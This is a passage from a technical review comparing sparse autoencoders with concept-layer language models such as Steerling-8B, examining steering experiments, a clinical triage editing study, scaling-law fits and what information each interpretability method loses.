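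Bal found five such pairs, in which deletion had no effect but steering had a strong and specific one. Someone who saw how well steering worked could then monitor the feature and miss every case of "cold". Taking the sign of the similarity into account should rule out these matches. It wouldn't help with the other cause, which occurs in poorly trained TopK SAEs, where a feature points the right way but other features displace it from the top k.

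These percentages apply only to the toy model. When Bal tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, only seven had a close enough match, and one of the seven was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is. But the experiment shows that researchers should check the encoder and the dictionary direction separately, since one can work without the other.

### Steerling-8B's failure and repair

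A concept layer might seem to avoid these difficulties, since the model itself computes with the concept vectors. Madsen and colleagues argue that steering should therefore work better than with directions fitted afterwards. They inject γe_c at every masked position, where e_c is the concept's unit-length vector and the strength is

γ = τ / (largest value of e_c · W_y over all tokens y)

where τ is the same for all concepts. If e_c raises the logit of its most favoured token by 0.5 and τ is 10, then γ is 20. This makes concepts comparable if their vectors go straight to the output layer. In practice, the method adds the vector at several layers, and the layers in between can alter it, so the actual effects can still differ.

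The researchers tested 72 random concepts on a late pretraining checkpoint. A language model rated each 128-token continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. They combined the two averages with a harmonic mean:

| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
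| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model brought out the concept slightly more than prompting did, but produced much worse text. For about a third of the concepts, adding the concept's vector at any strength left its activation at the concept layer close to zero. These tended to be the rarer concepts.

Madsen and colleagues explain that the model never encountered an injected vector in pretraining. There may also be a more basic reason. Steerling-8B uses a concept's vector only after its last transformer layer, when it adds up the concepts for the output layer. Pretraining doesn't require earlier layers to treat that vector as a sign of the concept, and the head that detects the concept has separate weights. The vector is therefore part of the model's normal computation at the concept layer, but not necessarily in the layers where the researchers injected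 it.

To repair this, they added four short steering phases near the start of mid-training. They injected vectors at tokens labelled with the concept and used two new losses:

L_respond = −average of log a_c

L_express = −average of log p(words typical of concept c)

Here a_c is the concept's strength at an injected position. The first loss at that position is about 4.6 if a_c stays at 0.01 and about 0.1 if a_c is 0.9. The second loss falls as the model gives more probability to the concept's typical words. Training kept the usual language-modelling loss to keep the text coherent, but not the ordinary concept losses.

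The combined score rose from 1.020 to 1.148, but mid-training also changed many other things. A separate experiment isolated the effect of the steering phases by comparing two runs of 10 billion tokens that differed only in these phases. The score was 1.088 without them and 1.189 with them. Most of the improvement was in quality, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139, while the concept rating rose only from 1.208 to 1.244. The steering phases seem mainly to have helped the model write coherently while being steered.

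Steering may not have caught up with prompting. The prompting score of 1.156 comes from the pretrained model, and the mid-trained model is better at nearly everything, so prompting may have improved too. Combining the averages can also make a method look better than it is. If half the answers scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages and the combined score would be 1, although every answer failed in one respect. When Madsen and colleagues instead combined the ratings for each answer before averaging, the scores fell to 0.843 before mid-training and 0.963 after it.

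### Whether a trained response shows natural use

The steering losses reward almost exactly what the benchmark measures. A good score after this training shows that the training worked, but not whether the model uses the concept the same way without steering.

Suppose reading about contracts activates feature A in an early layer. A then activates feature B in a later layer, and B makes legal words more likely. Training the model to respond to steering could strengthen this pathway. It could instead teach the model a separate rule, to favor legal words when a "contract law" vector is injected, without changing A or B. Steering would work equally well in both cases.

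Madsen and colleagues' validity condition requires that training prepare the model for an intervention. This is reasonable if people need to rely on the control, and without such training an intervention can fail even when the model uses the concept. But the training can also create the response that the test measures, so the intervention may succeed even if the model doesn't use the concept.

For this reason, the weaker results from before the steering phases are better evidence of how the model naturally uses its concepts. Injecting a concept's vector raised the average concept rating from 0.033 to 1.072, even though the model hadn't yet been trained to respond to injections. The language-modelling and concept losses must have given many of the vectors effects that match their concepts. This evidence doesn't cover the third of concepts that stayed inactive.

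Researchers could learn more by leaving some concepts out of the steering phases and testing them afterwards. The model wouldn't have practised those concepts, so practice couldn't explain success on them, though it might still have learned a general rule for injected vectors. A more direct test would be to take ordinary text about contracts, lower the strength of "contract law" at the concept layer while holding the remainder fixed, and compare the change in the model's word choices with the change from rewriting the passage to be about something else.

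### Correcting errors in clinical triage

Only a few studies apply both kinds of method to the same practical problem. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model's mistakes in deciding which patients needed urgent attention. Physicians reviewed 400 cases and found a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, in 144. Steerling-8B detected 51 of these hazards, and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, detected 65.

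For each case, the researchers picked the 20 Steerling-8B concepts whose strengths differed most between detected and missed hazards, leaving out the case itself. They then set all 20 to the same value. The most successful value was zero. The table covers the 132 hazards in cases that a physician had written for the study, of which the unedited model detected 47:

| Edit to Steerling-8B | Misses corrected (of 85) | Detections lost (of 47) | Hazards detected afterwards |
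|---|---|---|---|
| 20 selected concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 | 44 |

The selected concepts did no better than random ones, so Basu and colleagues conclude that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general. Setting each concept to a high but realistic value corrected 19 misses but lost 24 detections.

Setting a few random concepts to zero changed the answer in 55 of 132 cases. The average concept strength in these cases was only about 0.0001, so these edits should have had almost no effect, and something other than the concepts must have been responsible for the changes.

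One possible cause is that Steerling-8B's software leaves out the remainder whenever a user sets the strength of a labelled concept. If the version in this study did so, every edit would have disturbed the model in much the same way, regardless of which concepts the researchers chose. Another possible cause is chance. The baseline answers were randomly sampled, so some might have changed in a second run even without an edit. Running the software with every concept set to its existing strength would have tested for both causes.

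There are other reasons not to generalise this result to all concept layers. Basu and colleagues selected concepts by the size of the difference, regardless of its direction, so they may have pushed some concepts the wrong way. They edited the concept layer instead of using the injection method that Guide Labs recommends. They describe the concepts as medical, although Atlas covers general text. The unedited model also barely distinguished hazards from harmless cases, flagging 35 per cent of hazards and 30 per cent of harmless cases. Even a perfect way of strengthening its existing judgement might not have helped much.

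Basu and colleagues found 3,695 SAE features in Qwen associated with hazards and set the top 20 to their average strength in hazard cases that Qwen had detected. This corrected none of Qwen's misses and caused no new ones. Doubling the strengths also had no effect, nor did editing random features.

They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit because the same information was available elsewhere. This is possible, but they didn't test it. They could have checked, for instance, whether the edit's effect on activations faded from layer to layer. The SAE was also very poor. They trained it on 62,662 tokens, compared with 40 billion for OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token. With so many features active, changing 20 of them may have little effect.

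It is still suspicious that no answers changed at all. Basu and colleagues describe replacing the activation with the SAE's output and don't mention adding back the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. With an SAE this weak, the replacement alone should have changed some answers. In the same model, adding a small random vector to a later layer corrected seven misses and lost seven detections. The edit may never have properly reached the model, so the result is very weak evidence about SAE steering.

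The most successful edit added a large multiple of the average difference between Qwen's activations on detected and missed hazards, without using an SAE or a concept layer. It corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost only four of 65 detections. But the researchers calculated this difference from the same cases they tested it on, and they ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at the same strength. Their comparison also leaves out the 256 harmless cases, so an edit that simply made Qwen raise the alarm more often would look good even if it caused many more false alarms.

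### The same concepts in four small models

Barbiero and colleagues compared concept layers under more controlled conditions. They trained four small language models on simple children's stories, with the same 623 concepts and the same four-layer transformer. The models had between about 5 million and 10 million parameters and differed mainly in what they did with information that the concepts didn't cover:

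- The strict model has no remainder, so every prediction depends on the concepts alone.
- The unrestricted model has a remainder that can carry anything, including information about the listed concepts.
- The isolated model, which Barbiero and colleagues designed, first predicts from the concepts and then uses a remainder to correct that prediction. Training the remainder can't alter the part that uses the concepts.
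- The Steerling-like model has a remainder that training discourages from repeating what the concepts express.

The isolated model's training also encourages what Barbiero and colleagues call consistency. If setting "round" to zero lowers the logit for "apple" by 0.5 in the part that uses only concepts, the logit should fall by the same amount in the full model. Consistency is close to the agreement condition because it concerns the size of the effect as well as its direction.

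They changed a concept and measured the average effect on the model's next-token probabilities. They also switched groups of related concepts off and on, and recorded how much probability the model gave to tokens associated with the group.

| Model | Average effect of a concept | Probability of the group's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The reference for the others | More than doubles when the group is on |
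| Unrestricted | About a third of the strict model's | Rises less |
| Isolated | About two-thirds of the strict model's | More than doubles |
| Steerling-like | The weakest of the four | Rises from near zero to about the strict model's level |

A remainder can undermine control, as in the unrestricted model. If the concept strength and the remainder both encode that an object is round, changing the strength alters only one copy. The isolated model's concepts kept about twice as much influence, and their effect was the same whether its remainder was on or off. Concepts have the most influence in the strict model, but it predicts text far less well than the others.

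The Steerling-like model's low average may be due more to how it was edited than to its design. In the other three models, the researchers changed concept strengths directly at the concept layer. In the Steerling-like model, they injected concept vectors into early layers, as Steerling-8B's developers do. Injection prevents a recalculated remainder from cancelling the edit, but the vector must still pass through the rest of the transformer, which can weaken or change it. If the model's training included nothing like Steerling-8B's steering phases, those layers would also not have been trained to respond to such a vector.

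In the second test, the Steerling-like model showed the sharpest contrast of the four between a group being off and on, which suggests that the injected vectors still affected the intended part of the output. An edit can have a small effect on the probabilities overall but a large effect on the few tokens that matter, and the second effect is more useful for controlling what a model writes about. Measuring how much a model normally relies on a concept requires a different comparison, in which all four models receive the same kind of edit. The simplest would change concept strengths directly in every model and hold the Steerling-like model's remainder fixed.

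## What a concept layer costs in performance, and what each method leaves out

Of the four small story models, the strict one gave its concepts the most influence over the output and was the worst at predicting text. A concept layer may therefore make a model less capable. An SAE that only reads activations doesn't change the model's performance, but its dictionary leaves out part of what the activations contain.

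### Guide Labs' scaling experiment

In describing an earlier design, Ismail and colleagues told readers, "You don't have to choose between capability and transparency." The main evidence for this comes from Madsen and colleagues, who trained four families of models: next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without a concept layer. For each of several computing budgets they trained four to six sizes of model, giving the smaller ones more text so that every model used about the same amount of compute. They estimated the best loss for each budget and fitted a power law to show how it falls as compute C grows:

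best loss = a × C^α

The more negative α is, the faster the loss falls. They also fitted an exponent for how quickly the best model size grows, and estimated the value the loss would approach with unlimited compute.

| Family | Loss exponent α | Size exponent | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 0.528 | 1.857 |
| Next-token with concept layer | −0.070 | 0.621 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 0.632 | 2.658 |
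| Diffusion with concept layer | −0.072 | 0.686 | 1.942 |

Losses are comparable only within each pair, because the diffusion figures estimate an upper bound on the loss.

The measured performance penalty of a concept layer shrank as compute increased. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount and that the penalty doesn't grow with scale, but when two curves have different exponents, the gap between them changes with compute. Across the budgets used for the concept models, the exponents imply that these models' loss fell by about 3 per cent relative to ordinary next-token models and by about 6 per cent relative to ordinary diffusion models.

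The uncertainty ranges for the floors overlap within each pair. Taken literally, the floors would mean that concept models eventually predict text much better than ordinary ones, but nothing in the design explains such an advantage.

### Why the smallest concept models do badly

A more likely reason for the steeper curves is that every concept model has the same 33,732 labelled concepts, whatever its size. In the smallest model, the transformer has 9 million parameters and the concept layer has 74 million. In the largest, the concept layer makes up only about 5 per cent of all parameters.

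The concept layer also uses compute. By Madsen and colleagues' formula, it accounts for about two-thirds of the smallest model's compute per token, but only 4 per cent of the largest model's. With the same compute budget, the smallest concept model can therefore train on only about a third as much text as an ordinary model with the same transformer.

Small models are best for small budgets, so this overhead raises the loss most at the low end of the curve and makes the curve steeper. Madsen and colleagues acknowledged this bias and used somewhat higher budgets for the concept models to reduce it.

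The shrinking overhead could hide a cost that grows with scale. Suppose the concept models' loss is higher by 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 at three increasing budgets. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cost plus overhead | 0.10 + 0.45 | 0.10 + 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.05 |
| Growing cost plus overhead | 0.05 + 0.50 | 0.10 + 0.20 | 0.15 + 0 |

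The experiment is good evidence that the drop in performance doesn't grow quickly over the compute budgets tested, but it can't show that the drop is constant. The listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, though Madsen and colleagues describe the range as three orders of magnitude. Giving smaller models proportionally smaller concept libraries would help separate the overhead from any lasting drop in performance.

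The size exponent is even less reliable. For diffusion models with a concept layer, it rose from 0.574 before the last phase of training to 0.686 afterwards, a change about twice as large as the shift that Madsen and colleagues attribute to the concept layer.

### Predicting Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues used the small concept models to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, which was trained with about 250 times the experiment's largest compute budget. They predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Steerling-8B's perplexity was therefore about 12 per cent higher than predicted.

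This prediction is fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation, and a simple power law without a floor did much worse, predicting 2.25. But it only tests whether the performance of concept models is predictable. Measuring how much the concept layer lowers performance at this size would require an ordinary diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same data.

The explanations seem to improve with scale. Among the small models, those trained with more compute detected concepts more accurately, had less overlap between labelled and discovered concepts, drew a smaller share of their output from the remainder, and had concept vectors that fitted their names better. Increasing model size mainly improved detection and reduced overlap, while adding training text mainly improved the fit with the names, so no single split between model size and training text is best for every measure.

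Predictions of these measures were less consistent. Steerling-8B's actual overlap was 1.55, where lower is better. This was better than the 2.16 predicted by a fit based on compute alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a fit based on both model size and training text. The second fit explained the small models better.

### Steerling-8B against its peers

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, including Meta's LLaMA models, DeepSeek 7B and LLaDA 8B, another masked diffusion model. They say that the other base models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The first two rows below use all the benchmarks and models in each of their comparisons. The last two use only the four benchmarks and five other models that appear in both comparisons.

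| | Steerling-8B | Peer average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, all results | 51.6 | 57.8 | 6.2 |
| Instruction-tuned models, all results | 33.6 | 45.4 | 11.8 |
| Base models, shared results | 37.8 | 42.8 | 5.0 |
| Instruction-tuned models, shared results | 38.7 | 53.5 | 14.8 |

The Steerling-8B base model's average score is about 11 per cent below its peers', which is respectable given the difference in compute. The model beat LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B. After instruction tuning, the shortfall was 26 per cent, and it beat only LLaMA2 7B. Results on the shared benchmarks show that benchmark choice doesn't explain the wider gap. Instruction tuning raised the peers' average by almost 11 points and Steerling-8B's by less than one.

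We can't tell how much of either gap comes from the concept layer, because the models had different training data and instruction tuning, and many of the scores come from other groups' reports. Some of Steerling-8B's problems had causes unrelated to its concepts. Its pretraining data contained little mathematics or code, and a schedule that hid most of the text late in pretraining seems to have damaged its general knowledge.

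Mid-training repaired much of this damage, raising the model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, by 17 points. In a short comparison that started from the same pretrained model, MMLU rose from 29.8 to 41.6 with evenly spread masking but fell to 28.0 with heavy masking. Training choices like these can change benchmark scores by more than the average gap between Steerling-8B and its peers.

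Training the model to respond to steering seems to have had little effect on its performance. In the separate experiment that isolated the steering phases, none of the five benchmark scores changed by more than 1.6 points, and two improved.

### Training without a remainder

Madsen and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with and without a remainder. Without one, its loss was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best of four endings to a passage, its accuracy levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of 36. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

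The test may overstate how much performance a model loses by relying on concepts, because the model's discovered concepts could use only 256 of its 2,304 dimensions. In another test, removing this limit while keeping the remainder didn't improve performance, but it raised concept contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90. A remainder can apparently make up for the limit, so the limit may do more harm in a model without one. A fairer test would remove both the remainder and the limit on discovered concepts.

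Barbiero and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance with their strict model, which has neither a remainder nor discovered concepts. Its perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary model trained on the same stories, so its loss was at least 2.3 higher. Adding a remainder closed most of the gap. Their isolated model came closest to the ordinary one, but with its remainder switched off it did about as badly as the strict model. The isolated model may have predicted text better than the Steerling-like one because its remainder can reuse information from the concepts.

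Barbiero and colleagues say their approach matches ordinary language models without compromising interpretability. Their results are less clear, since the models with remainders are described as within "a small factor" of the ordinary model's perplexity. Even a factor of 1.2 would raise the loss by 0.18. The ordinary model was also the smallest, with 4.2 million parameters compared with 6.0 million for the isolated model.

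### Why named concepts aren't enough

Suppose Tom has lost a ball in one story and a kite in another. Both stories activate the concepts "toys" and "losing something", and both reach the words "Tom looked for his". A model that predicts from only those two concepts must make the same prediction for both stories. If the stories are equally common, its best prediction gives "ball" and "kite" a probability of one half each, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that uses the whole activation could predict the right word every time.

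Barbiero and colleagues express the general point as a chain of inequalities:

I(y; ŷ) ≤ I(y; c) ≤ I(y; h)

Here, I measures how much information one variable carries about another, y is the correct next token, c is the set of concept strengths, h is the activation, and ŷ is the prediction. Since the model calculates the concepts from the activation, they can't carry more information about the next token than the activation does. The prediction can lose even more information if the rule that maps concepts to tokens is too simple. For example, a linear rule can't make a word likely only when exactly one of two concepts is present.

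More concepts would help, but a list specific enough to distinguish every ball from every kite would start to resemble the vocabulary. Graded concept strengths could also carry the missing detail through leakage. Barbiero and colleagues guarded against this by training the part that predicts tokens on the correct concept labels, which helps explain why their strict model did so badly. Ruling out both leakage and a remainder makes predictions much worse, at least with a concept list of this size.

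### What an SAE leaves out

Researchers measure how much an SAE's features miss by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and checking how much the model's loss rises. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping this test separate from reconstruction error because the two can give conflicting results, as they did for BatchTopK.

Researchers often compare this rise in loss with the rise from setting the activation to zero. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 10 with the activation set to zero. The reconstruction then recovers (10 − 3.2)/(10 − 3.0), or 97 per cent, of the loss.

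The same result looks much worse as lost compute. To make this conversion, researchers ask how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the higher loss. With the exponent of −0.060 that Madsen and colleagues found for small next-token models, the answer is

(3.2/3.0)^(−1/0.060) ≈ 0.34

The model now predicts text only as well as one trained with about a third of the compute. If the same scaling exponent applied to GPT-4, the tenfold reduction in effective compute that Gao and colleagues reported would mean a loss about 15 per cent higher.

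That damage comes from replacing the activation at a single layer, and errors can build up when researchers replace several. But GPT-4 was not trained with these reconstructions, whereas the concept models without remainders could adapt throughout training. The results therefore don't show which method captures more of what a model needs. For a fairer comparison, researchers could fit an SAE to the last activation of an ordinary model, train a concept-layer version of that model on the same data, and convert the loss of each into compute, with and without the remainder.

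The two methods also require different work from developers. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours, though an ordinary model would have needed most of that. The extra work was in the concept layer itself and in labelling over a trillion tokens. Training an SAE for a model of similar size can take about 12 GPU-hours, but it covers only one layer. Barbiero and colleagues add that each new version of a model may have different features, so people would have to match them to human concepts again after every release.

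### Structure in the SAE's remainder

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) found a good deal of structure in the remainder, the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Leaving it out of an explanation may therefore matter more than leaving out random noise would. A linear rule could predict about half of the remainder from the original activation, and its length even better. Larger SAEs also mostly did poorly on the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

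The half that the linear rule couldn't predict seemed to contain fewer features that the SAE had yet to learn, but it still accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions. A larger dictionary may therefore capture some of what is missing, but probably not all of it.

### Sparse probes and ordinary probes

Another way to look for lost information is to train one classifier on SAE features and another on the original activations. The SAE calculates its features from the activation, so the inequality that limits concept layers also applies here, and the features can't contain information that the activation lacks. They could still make a concept easier to learn from a few examples if the dictionary had already isolated it.

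Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found no overall advantage for SAEs in their classification tests. Their results with scarce data are the strongest evidence against SAEs as classifiers, because scarce data should favour a method that has already found the right features. But the tests don't measure exactly how much information the SAE lost. Training a classifier only on what the SAE fails to reconstruct would test more directly whether the lost information includes a particular concept.

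The apparent advantage of SAEs also depends on which ordinary classifier they are compared with. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that some favourable results for SAEs came from comparisons with a classifier that read only the last token's activation. SAE features combined across tokens lost much of their apparent advantage when Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary classifier combine activations from the whole text too.

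Lamsiyah and colleagues found a similar gap when steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reply in a chosen language. Steering with the average difference between activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two were applied at different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. Such losses also matter less when the aim is to discover concepts.
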